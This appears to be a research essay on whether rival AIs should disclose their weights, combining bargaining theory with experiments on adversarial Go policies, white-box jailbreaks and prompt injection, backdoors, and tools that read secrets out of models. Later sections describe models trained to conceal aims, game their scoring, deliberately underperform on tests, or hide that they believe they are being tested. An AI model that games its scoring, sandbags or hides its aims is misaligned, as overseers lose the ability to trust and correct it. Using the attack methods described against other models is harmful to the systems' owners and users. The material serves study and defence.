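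In the proof, each player submits a device, a rule that fixes what the player will disclose and do depending on the devices the others submit. The players agree on a set of devices in advance. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all disclose their information to one another and carry out the deal. If one player submits something else, the others share their information among themselves, tell that player nothing, and play *τ* against it. That player then gets at most the maximum above, which is no more than the deal was worth to it, so nobody gains by switching.

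In the war example, the punishment can be mild. If side 1 refuses to bind itself, side 2 stays silent and they bargain as before, which gives side 1 an average of 0.56 instead of 0.62.

Some deals that the theorem allows leave one side worse off than if nothing were disclosed. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a division in which each side's share equals its chance of winning the war, so side 2 would get 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. With the numbers used here, side 1 would average 0.54, less than the 0.56 it gets without disclosure. This is still an equilibrium, because side 2 could use its device to threaten to reject every offer, which would always lead to war and give side 1 only 0.44. If side 1 could choose whether to enter a game with such devices, it might reasonably stay out.

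### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that players cannot disclose anything false, that they start with the same probability estimates, and that a device controls its owner's later behaviour. The last assumption matters most here because, once side 1 knows where the weak point is, it would gain 0.05 by attacking, and only the binding promise stops it. The promise must also hold for as long as the weak point exists, which could be much longer than the negotiation.

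Side 1's promise not to attack may not need to be perfectly reliable. Suppose a strong side 2 is certain to receive its 0.65 but thinks side 1 will keep the promise only with probability *r*. Side 2 then expects 0.65 − 0.15(1 − *r*), which is more than 0.6 if *r* is above two thirds. If the attack would destroy side 2, side 2 would need to be far more confident in the promise.

People can sometimes rely on the law for such promises. In 2008, for instance, the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results, and a patient can share a result with some confidence because courts and regulators enforce the ban. DiGiovanni and Clifton want players to manage without a trusted third party, so the devices themselves have to enforce the promises. They say that neither today's human institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities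 this requires.

The order of disclosure is also a problem. Side 2 should disclose only after checking that side 1 is bound, but to check, it must read side 1's device, and side 1 will want to read side 2's. If an AI's commitments and secrets are in the same weights, its rival learns the secrets while checking the commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that a player who shares its code may give away its private information without getting the other's. They suggest keeping strategy and secrets in separate modules, or having copies of the AIs inspect each other inside a secure box.

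The devices in the proof are as fragile as CliqueBot, since each works only with the exact devices the players agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt the program that cooperates outright with a small probability, here *ε*, and otherwise simulates its opponent, and they apply the same rule to disclosure. A player who departs from the deal can gain at most *u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1), where *u* is now the largest payoff in the game. With *ε* = 0.01 and *u* = 1, that is about 0.02. But the program also has about a 1% chance of disclosing its secret unconditionally, even to a player who cheats. An AI might find that hard to accept if the secret were its weights, because it could never undo the disclosure.

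### Proving one thing at a time

The difficulty arises only because side 2 must disclose both its strength and the location of its weak point, or neither. If it could prove its strength alone, it wouldn't need a promise that side 1 won't exploit the weak point. A strong side 2 could disclose its strength safely, and unravelling could follow, with side 1 treating silence as a sign of weakness and all but the weakest types disclosing as a result.

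DiGiovanni and Clifton think advanced AIs may have this difficulty. They warn that an AI could expose exploitable information if it must share all the parameters of a neural network "that lacks cleanly separated modules". In such a network, the same parameters may reveal both what the AI can do and how to defeat it, so it couldn't disclose one without the other. They compare this to an older economic model in which a firm refuses to disclose anything because it would have to reveal a secret technology.

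Conditions may help even where players can separate their secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an auction in which both firms pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins, much as both sides in an arms race pay for their weapons. Each firm knows what the prize is worth to itself, a number equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and can prove it to the other. In one equilibrium, neither firm proves its value, and each bids half the square of that value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the bids are 0.32 and 0.18, so the first firm gains 0.48 and the second loses 0.18.

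With conditional disclosure, the firms could agree that both will reveal their values, the one with the higher value will bid 0.01, and the other will bid nothing. The higher-value firm then gains 0.79 and the other breaks even. A firm with value 0.6 has good reason to sign before it knows whether its value is the higher one, because signing raises its expected payoff from 0.18 to about 0.35. It would not want to reveal its value without such an agreement.

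A party that can choose which facts to prove to a rival has some power over that rival. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, consider a cautious player who always picks the option with the best worst case. Going left would give this player 0 or 2, and going right would give it 1 or 3, depending on the opponent's reply. It goes right and gets 3, while the opponent gets 2. But if the opponent truthfully commits to the reply that gives the cautious player 2 on the left, the cautious player goes left. It then gets 2, and the opponent gets 3. An AI that hands over all its weights gives up this advantage, because its rival decides what to look for.

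### What a secret bargaining limit is worth

An inspector who learns side 2's strength also learns the least side 2 would accept. In the example so far, this doesn't hurt a weak side 2, because side 1 already offers it only 0.2. The inspection would hurt a weak side 2 much more if side 1 had overestimated its strength.

Suppose side 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that side 2 is strong. Offering 0.2 would now lead to war most of the time and give side 1 an average of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Offering 0.6 gives it a certain 0.4, so it offers 0.6. A weak side 2 accepts and gets three times what it would have settled for. If side 1 could see that side 2 was weak, it would offer only 0.2. Keeping the limit secret is therefore worth 0.4 to a weak side 2, twice the two sides' combined losses from a war.

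In this case, the sides would not go to war even without disclosure, so whatever a weak side 2 loses by disclosing, side 1 gains. A strong side 2 has no reason to disclose either, since it already gets 0.6 and would expose its weak point. Because a strong side 2 also refuses, side 1 can't treat refusal as a sign of weakness, and this protects a weak side 2.

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows that unravelling can fail for this reason even without a weak point. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer can prove what a product is worth to her before a seller names a final price. If she proves the exact value, the seller charges that amount and she gains nothing. She therefore has no reason to distinguish herself from other buyers the way a strong AI distinguishes itself from weaker ones.

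The buyer may still gain by proving a range for her value rather than the exact number. Suppose her value is 0.4, but the seller knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If she discloses nothing, the seller's best price is 0.5 and she doesn't buy. If she proves only that her value is below 0.5, the seller's best price for her is 0.25. She then buys and gains 0.15, and the seller makes a sale it would have missed. Buyers who value the product at more than 0.5 can't prove the same thing, so they still pay 0.5. But if an AI's weights determine its exact limit, it can't reveal only a range by showing them.

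Keeping limits secret can also prevent worthwhile deals. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller both have private limits, in general no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that they make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Some deals fail because each side holds out for more than the other can give. An AI therefore has to compare the deals it would lose by hiding its limit with the worse terms it would get by showing it. It has more reason to disclose if its rival underestimates it than if its rival overestimates it.

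### If both sides are exposed

Only side 2 discloses anything in the war example. If both AIs showed their weights, each would learn the other's weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't work through this case, but a small addition to their example shows that the two losses would rarely cancel out.

Suppose that in a successful attack the attacker gains *g* and the victim loses *d*, whichever side attacks. After reading the other's weights, side 1 finds side 2's weak point with probability *r*₁, and side 2 finds side 1's with probability *r*₂. A side that finds nothing doesn't attack. On average, exposure changes side 1's payoff by *r*₁*g* − *r*₂*d* and side 2's by *r*₂*g* − *r*₁*d*. These changes add up to (*r*₁ + *r*₂)(*g* − *d*). Unless *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both zero, both changes can therefore be zero only if the attacker gains as much as the victim loses (*g* = *d*) and the two sides are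 equally likely to find a weak point (*r*₁ = *r*₂).

| Gain and cost of an attack | Chance of finding the weak point (side 1, side 2) | Change for side 1 | Change for side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 90%, 50% | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 100%, 100% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 90%, 50% | −0.03 | −0.11 |

Theft might come close to *g* = *d*, because the thief gets what the victim loses. Sabotage usually destroys more than the attacker gains, so mutual exposure would leave both sides worse off. The two AIs are also unlikely to be equally good at finding weaknesses in a network.

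These figures assume that each side attacks whenever it can. If the victim could always strike back, an attacker that gained 0.05 would then lose 0.15, so both might hold off. Mutual exposure would then be fairly safe, but it would be very dangerous if the first attack left the victim unable to respond.

Fearon compares this second situation to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is shot in the back can't retaliate.

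He also shows how an advantage from striking first affects the bargaining range. Take two evenly matched sides, each of which would bear a cost of 0.1 from fighting. If striking first gives no advantage, each expects 0.4 from war, and any division that gives both more than that is stable. Suppose instead that whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Each side then expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. These minimum shares add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. In general, no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the total cost of the war. Here it raises that chance by 0.3, and the total cost is 0.2. If the first striker won with probability 0.55, peace would still be possible, but the range of stable divisions would be half as wide as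 with no first-strike advantage.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more often narrow the range of possible deals and make other causes of war more dangerous. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed in a very large first-strike advantage, he finds no sign that they thought one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He adds that such a belief would have been surprising, since the same states had been living at peace with the same military technology. Two AIs that had just read each other's weights would have no such record to reassure them, because each would have only just learned how to disable the other.

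## Experiments: making a model fail or sway with access to its insides

The war example assumed that anyone who inspects side 2 will see its weak point. With a real network, a rival may miss weak points even after reading the weights, and may find some without them. If a rival would find a working attack with probability *y* without the weights and *z* after reading them, and the AI would lose *d* from the attack, disclosure raises the AI's expected loss by *d*(*z* − *y*).

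In that example, a strong side 2 lost 0.15 of the stakes to the attack, and would have gained 0.1 from an even split of what peace saves. Disclosing without conditions would therefore still leave it better off if the weights raised the rival's chance of success by less than 67 percentage points. If the attack took half the stakes, the limit would be 20 points. Experiments on real models give some idea of whether the true increase is above or below such limits.

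### Why gradients speed up the search

Suppose an attacker can change each of the *n* pixels in an image classifier's input by at most *ε*, too little for a person to notice. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to pixel *i*. Changing each pixel *i* by *δ*ᵢ moves the score by about Σ*g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ. An attacker who knows every *g*ᵢ can choose changes that all move the score in the same direction, for a total of about *ε*Σ|*g*ᵢ|. If every pixel matters equally, with |*g*ᵢ| = *g*, this is *nεg*. If the attacker instead changes each pixel by *ε* up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only about √*n* × *εg*. With 10,000 pixels, an attacker who knows the gradients can therefore move the score about 100 times as far with changes of the same size.

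*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) calls gradient attacks the greatest threat to a network whose insides the attacker can observe.

Seeing inside a model helps an attacker less when the input is text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable, and notes that one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). In games, an attacker's moves affect the result only through the rules and the opponent's replies, and nobody can calculate a gradient through those. So it wasn't obvious that seeing inside an opponent would help anyone beat it.

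### Watching an opponent think

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested attacks that use access to a model's insides, in a simulated football game where each AI controls a team of eleven. They first trained 20 target AIs for 50 million time steps each and froze them. Then they trained adversaries solely to beat a particular target.

The adversaries differed in what they could see. The black-box control saw only the pitch. A second type also saw how likely the target was to take each action at that moment, and the target's estimate of how well it was doing. A third saw the activations in the target's final layer, and a fourth saw all of this. None of them could use gradients through the target or change anything inside it.

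All three white-box types learned faster than the control and ended up stronger. The two with access to activations did best, and after 5 million steps they played as well as the control did after 50 million. Across 20 targets, the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

The control could play the frozen target as often as its training allowed, which a rival AI would seldom permit, so the experiment measures what reading the target's internal state adds to that practice. Disclosing the weights would let a rival do both. However, the white-box adversaries received the target's internal state live, during the match. A rival holding a copy of the weights could reproduce that state only by feeding the copy the same inputs as the original. In football both sides see the pitch, but an AI in a conflict could keep its sensor readings and working notes to itself, and the copy's internal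 state would then differ from the original's.

Casper and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by rewarding adversaries when the model produced toxic text. Nine white-box adversaries, which could read the model's internals, learned faster than nine controls that could not, but after 150,000 steps the two groups performed about equally well. Both groups could also alter the model's activations directly, so even the "black-box" controls had access that an ordinary outsider lacks.

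### How adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known attack on a very capable AI did not use its gradients or activations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes this attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. The adversary had what the paper calls gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position without limit and see the output, but could not read the weights or calculate gradients. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary trained.

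Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing themselves. The researchers instead trained the adversary on games against KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this trick with a simple rule, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

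They trained again, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72%. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

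The attack also worked, though rarely, on programs the adversary had never trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The Go result is evidence that a rival can learn to beat a model by running a private copy, without interpreting its weights. Anyone with KataGo's file could practise against it in secret, and that was enough. An owner who showed the weights but somehow prevented anyone from interpreting them would still have been exposed. So would an owner who kept the weights secret but let strangers send unlimited positions to the network.

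KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. The researchers then trained that adversary further against the improved program. Its win rate recovered to 47% against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, though each percentage point took more computing power than before.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against attackers with the same gray-box access as before. They tested this defence on later versions of KataGo. For the next, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it. For the last, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design.

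| Defence | Original adversary won | Newly trained adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent at most | 90% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs looked ahead by different amounts, so the rows aren't comparable with one another. But in every row the old attack nearly stopped working and a new one succeeded. The first new attack took 8% of the computing power the defender had used, and the second took 26%. Most of the new attacks were new versions of the ring trick, but in an unrelated one, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then forbade it from taking one back.

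These results are hard to extend to other AIs. Go is a pure contest with no element of chance, and an adversary can play millions of games with nothing at stake. But Tseng and colleagues expected robustness to be easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are so strong and a player has so few legal moves. An AI that reads text and controls equipment can be attacked in many more ways.

### The gap on current language models

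Researchers mostly study two kinds of failure in language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document or web page, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. Prompt injection is closer to what a rival would want, because it makes the model act against its owner.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 16 black-box jailbreak methods and four that require the weights, all on the same five small open models and 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

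| Model | Average, black-box | Average, white-box | Best black-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71% | 81% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90% | 98% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97% | 78% |

On average, the white-box methods succeeded 42.3% of the time and the black-box methods 36.8%. The gap varied by model, from 23.5 points in favour of the white-box methods to 13.3 points against them. A determined rival would use whatever worked best, so the best success rate matters more than the average. A rival with the weights could also use every black-box method. Adding the white-box methods to the black-box ones raised the best success rate by 8 to 11 points for three of the models, by 1 point for Phi-4 and not at all for Qwen3.

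Part of the variation has little to do with security. Without any attack, Ministral gave harmful answers to 55% of the requests, and many attacks made it less harmful because they disguised the request so heavily that the model couldn't follow it. If we count only the answers that an attack turned from safe to harmful, black-box and white-box methods have almost the same success rate, at 21.2% and 22.5%.

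A common reply to worries about disclosure is that attackers succeed so often without the weights that having them hardly matters. Results from Nasr and colleagues support this. They broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, with methods that included attacks devised by people as well as gradient methods. Against one defence, an attacker model that learned by trial and error succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient method 96%.

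But these models were easy to attack. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they added a strong defence against prompt injection to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Their defence adjusts how much attention each part of the network gives to text from untrusted sources, so that the model can read a web page without following instructions in it.

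For the black-box test, they trained a second language model to write injections, rewarding it when one worked. The best attacker succeeded against the undefended model 97% of the time, so access to the weights could have added at most 3 percentage points. Against the defended model, the best attacker succeeded only 10% of the time. For the white-box test, they used gradients to optimise each injection. On the same 100 test goals, this method succeeded against the defended model more than 50% of the time. The defence tripled the computation needed to about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per injection, which a modern AI chip can still do in a few minutes.

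Reading the weights raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the well-defended model and by almost nothing on the undefended one. The comparison somewhat favours the white-box method. The black-box attacker had to learn a general skill and apply it to new goals, while the white-box method worked on each goal separately and counted a success if any attempt worked. The researchers had also used another AI to tune the white-box method against this defence. A black-box attacker that put the same effort into each goal would probably have done better than 10%.

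Still, there is good reason to expect the gap to widen as defences improve, because an outsider learns from its successes and will have fewer of them. When Shilov and colleagues trained a black-box attacker directly on the defended model, it succeeded only about 3% of the time in training and learned little. An attacker trained on an easier version of the model ended up outperforming that attacker. With access to the weights, an attacker can use gradients to find changes that bring the model closer to failing, even when every attempt so far has been unsuccessful. Similarly, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training a model against an attacker model made it more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, but especially to black-box ones.

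An AI with enough at stake to negotiate with a rival would presumably have strong defences, so the larger gap seems the better guide. In the war example, a 40-point rise would cost a strong side 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, less than the 0.1 it would gain from an even split of the savings. But for an attack that cost half the stakes, the limit is 20 points, and a 40-point rise would be well over it. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading closed models can measure the gap for those models. Shilov and colleagues cite tests in which Claude and GPT models resisted prompt injection much better than the leading open ones.

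A rival without the weights can also attack a stand-in and hope that the attack carries over. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), attackers who practised on imitations of hate-speech detectors typically got past the real ones 21% to 52% of the time, compared with 80% to 99% for those who attacked the detectors directly. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), attacks on image classifiers worked less well when developed on a separately trained stand-in than on an exact copy. An approximate copy, reconstructed from measurements of a chip's power use, did as well as the exact one. An AI built by lightly retraining a public model might therefore have less to lose by disclosing its weights than one built from scratch, because its rival can already download something close to it.

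### Levers for manipulation

A rival may want to sway an AI rather than break it. A swayed AI would still look normal on most tests, and its owner might never find out.

The evidence here is thinner, and the nearest experiments use attacks made without access to the model's insides. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes tests in which an attacker model wraps a harmful request in a single persuasive message. This worked 0.42% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on the updated version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also refused fewer adversarial prompts, but the gap in success rates remained when the testers counted only the prompts that the models answered, so they concluded that the update had made the model easier to persuade.

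Rates like these matter much more if a rival can rehearse on a private copy of the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each new argument has an independent 0.42% chance of working. A rival that tried 50 arguments on the AI itself would have about a 19% chance of finding one that worked, and the 49 or so failed attempts could make the AI suspicious. It could instead try 1,000 on the copy, with a 98% chance of finding at least one that worked, and then use that one in the real talks. The true benefit is probably smaller. Some AIs may refuse certain concessions whatever the argument, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. An argument that works on the copy could also fail on the original, which has its own instructions, notes and memory of the dispute.

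A rival that could read the model's internals could rehearse its arguments more efficiently. A model's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, often look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait or an attitude, such as flattery or willingness to refuse. Moving the point along the refusal direction changes how likely the model is to refuse. A rival that had found such a direction could measure how far each argument shifted its copy, instead of learning only whether the copy gave in. Those measurements would help it improve its arguments even when every one had failed, much as a gradient helps an attacker whose injections have all failed.

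*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models seem to use largely the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language, but separate harmful requests from harmless ones less reliably outside English. This helps explain why jailbreaks in earlier experiments worked better in languages that were rare in a model's training. It is much less certain that anyone could use such a finding to construct an effective argument in a negotiation, because a rival who knows that an AI has an internal direction for fear of loss still doesn't know which sentence would move the AI in that direction.

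A hidden trigger, or backdoor, would give a rival far more influence over a model. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then behave quite differently. The model's owner may not know the backdoor exists. A rival that recovered the phrase from the weights could use it in ordinary conversation.

Finding tampering in a model is hard, which helps the owner. Zingg and colleagues report that some detectors work well, with or without the weights, but often fail when the tampering doesn't depend on a trigger. They also cite a theoretical result that someone can plant a backdoor that nobody could detect even by reading the weights. Having a clean version of the model for comparison makes the search easier. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives examples of small edits that can be seen by comparing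 the edited weights with the originals. The owner is more likely than the rival to have those originals, unless the AI is a modified version of a public model.

### Reading the weights and changing them

A rival that holds a copy of the AI can change the copy, but it will face the original in the conflict. Unless the rival breaks into the machine that runs the original, it can affect the original only through inputs: moves, messages, documents and whatever the AI's sensors pick up. Many striking results in this field come from attackers who could do more than supply inputs.

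| Experiment | Saw internal state | Used gradients | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | No | No | No |
| Football, black-box control | No | No | No |
| Football, white-box | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-2, black-box control | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-2, white-box | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompt injection, white-box | Yes | Yes | No |

The GPT-2 attackers changed the model's activations directly to make it produce toxic text. Casper and colleagues point out that this is easier than finding an input with the same effect, because there are many patterns of activations that no input produces. Their GPT-2 results therefore overstate what a rival could do by talking to the original model. So do experiments in which researchers retrain a model to remove its safeguards, or add a trait's direction to its activations. These show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, which is a separate danger.

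Changing the copy can still help a rival decide what to look for. The rival could suppress one attitude at a time, see which one keeps the copy from conceding, and aim its arguments at that attitude. But it would then have to find words that have the same effect as the suppression, and the prompt injection experiment is better evidence of how often that succeeds.

Mutual disclosure doesn't normally let either side change the other's AI. Some verification schemes might, for example if an inspector installed monitoring software on the other side's machines. An AI should regard that as a much larger concession than letting its rival read its weights.

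### Secrecy as a defence

Computer security experts have long objected to "security by obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this objection to AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, arguing that secrecy tends to produce a false sense of safety and that open systems improve because many people look for flaws and report them. On this view, an AI that couldn't withstand a rival seeing its weights was never secure, and hiding them only delays the discovery of its flaws.

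This argument has some merit. Weights can leak, and attacks on other models may carry over, so an AI whose only protection is that nobody has seen its weights is in a bad position whether or not it makes a deal. But while Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy, they also concede that it can make a well-built system harder to attack, as one layer of protection among several.

The analogy also fails in two ways when an AI shows its weights to a rival. Kerckhoffs could accept an enemy learning the design of a cipher because its users still had a key, a small secret they could change at once if the enemy learned it too. Weights contain both the design and the key, and changing them is slow. Open software improves because its readers report the flaws they find, but a rival has a strong incentive to keep them secret. Even if a treaty obliged the rival to report flaws, it couldn't easily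 prove that it had reported them all.

An owner can search its own weights for flaws without showing them to anyone. Casper and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an advantage for the defender, because developers have the weights and attackers usually don't. Disclosing the weights to a rival removes that advantage. Their results also suggest that finding flaws is easier than fixing them. When they trained a simulated running robot against an adversary to make it more robust, giving the adversary access to the robot's internals brought no clear improvement.

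Zingg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fully open language models. A programmer can often repair a flaw in software by changing a few lines, but lightly retraining a language model is unreliable and sometimes only makes the flaw harder to find. They think a developer who wants to be sure of removing a flaw has to retrain the model from scratch, and even that may not be enough, because a model can produce harmful output that was not in its training data. They add that better tools could change this assessment. If owners could repair networks as easily as software, the experts' objection to secrecy would be much stronger for weights.

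### Retraining after disclosure

An owner can still try to make the rival's knowledge out of date. The results of the Go experiments are fairly encouraging, provided the rival doesn't see the new version. Against all three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested, the original adversary won few games or none. Over the nine rounds of attack and retraining, adversaries could usually beat the version of KataGo they had trained against and the older ones, but they usually lost to newer versions. They started winning again only after training against the new network.

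Other evidence is less favourable to retraining as a defence. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, approximate copies were just as useful as the originals for designing attacks, so light retraining might change an AI's weights without protecting it. Zingg and colleagues note that attacks designed against one language model sometimes work on others, including some unrelated ones. Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the overall success rate of attacks fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1.

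If the owner retrained the model, a rival that had stored only a list of inputs that once worked might lose most of its advantage, while one that understood why they worked would know where to start on the new version. The vision transformer in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* shared no weights with KataGo, and the original adversary beat it in only 2.5% of games. But a human expert could reproduce the new attack on it, as on the retrained versions of KataGo. Someone who understands that Go programs misjudge rings can look for a new way to build one.

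## Experiments: reading knowledge, plans and limits out of a model

A rival can benefit from an AI's weights without making the AI fail. The rival may want to know what the AI is trying to achieve, what it plans to do next, or how little it would settle for. Researchers test how much an investigator could learn by training models to keep a secret and then trying to uncover it.

### Three ways to read a model

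The simplest tool is a probe, a classifier like the earlier one for identifying a user's politics from a model's activations. Suppose a rival wants to know when an AI is about to break a promise. It runs its copy of the AI through a few thousand situations, notes which ones end in a broken promise, and records the activations *h* at the same point in each run. It then fits a list of numbers *u* and a constant *b* so that *u*·*h* + *b* is positive in the runs that ended in a broken promise and negative in the others. In a new situation, the rival predicts a broken promise if the sum is positive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected misbehaviour by models with backdoors.

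The rival can use a probe to answer only the question they trained it on, and the probe can detect the wrong thing. If most of the broken promises in the training examples concerned money, the probe may just detect talk of money.

Other tools turn activations into text, so the rival doesn't need to know what to look for in advance. A language model's last step converts its final activations into a probability for every possible next word. The "logit lens" applies that step to the activations of a middle layer. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a test on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. While the model wrote its hints, the probability of the secret word, "smile", peaked around layers 30 to 37. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from a newer lens based on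 how the model's output responds to changes in a middle layer. This lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor, mostly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readings.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that produces whole descriptions instead of the lists of words these lenses produce. It starts with two copies of the target model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. The training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more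 informative as training went on.

Some descriptions named a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implied it. Others, from pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Such descriptions would be very useful to a rival rehearsing on a private copy, because a copy that suspects a rehearsal may not behave like the original.

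The third method is to question the copy repeatedly under varied conditions. The rival can use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the copy's reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the copy continue. It can have the copy write the user's next message, since a model trained to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. It can also use a second model to generate many different prompts. Researchers call these black-box methods because they use only inputs and outputs. However, a company that sells access to a model can block prefilling, and only a private copy allows unlimited questions, so whatever a rival learns this way is also a disadvantage of disclosing the weights.

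### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word. Another answered as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The third followed an extra instruction in its prompt, written in a simple code called Base64, but would not reveal the instruction. A smaller model tried to guess the secret from a transcript and the output of one tool.

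When the investigator could ask for the secret directly, prefilling and writing the user's turn both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the coded instruction. That rate is less impressive for gender, because a random guess is right half the time, and the investigator had five guesses at the instruction. The white-box tools also did better than the transcript alone in both cases, but by a smaller margin. Hardly anything worked on the secret word, though prefilling did notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

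The white-box tools often failed on direct questions because a model doesn't need to use the secret to refuse to answer, so the secret may not appear in its activations. They were more useful in ordinary conversations, where the model had to use what it knew. A rival looking for an AI's plan might therefore learn more by giving its copy of the AI a task that requires the plan than by asking what the plan is.

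Some readings were misleading. One tool sometimes listed words for both genders for the same model. As a check, Cywiński and colleagues also gave the investigator readings from the original models, which had no secret. These readings mostly didn't help, and sometimes made its guesses worse. In an early draft, white-box tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, because the researchers had trained the model hiding it on little except its secret, which distorted its activations.

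### Models trained to hide an aim

A hidden aim is harder to find than a hidden word, because the investigator doesn't know what kind of thing to look for. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this. Three of the teams found the aim. In a similar contest that Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran the same year, investigators couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests just by querying them, without access to their weights.

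People can't repeat such a contest once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or casting doubt on AI regulation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

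| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
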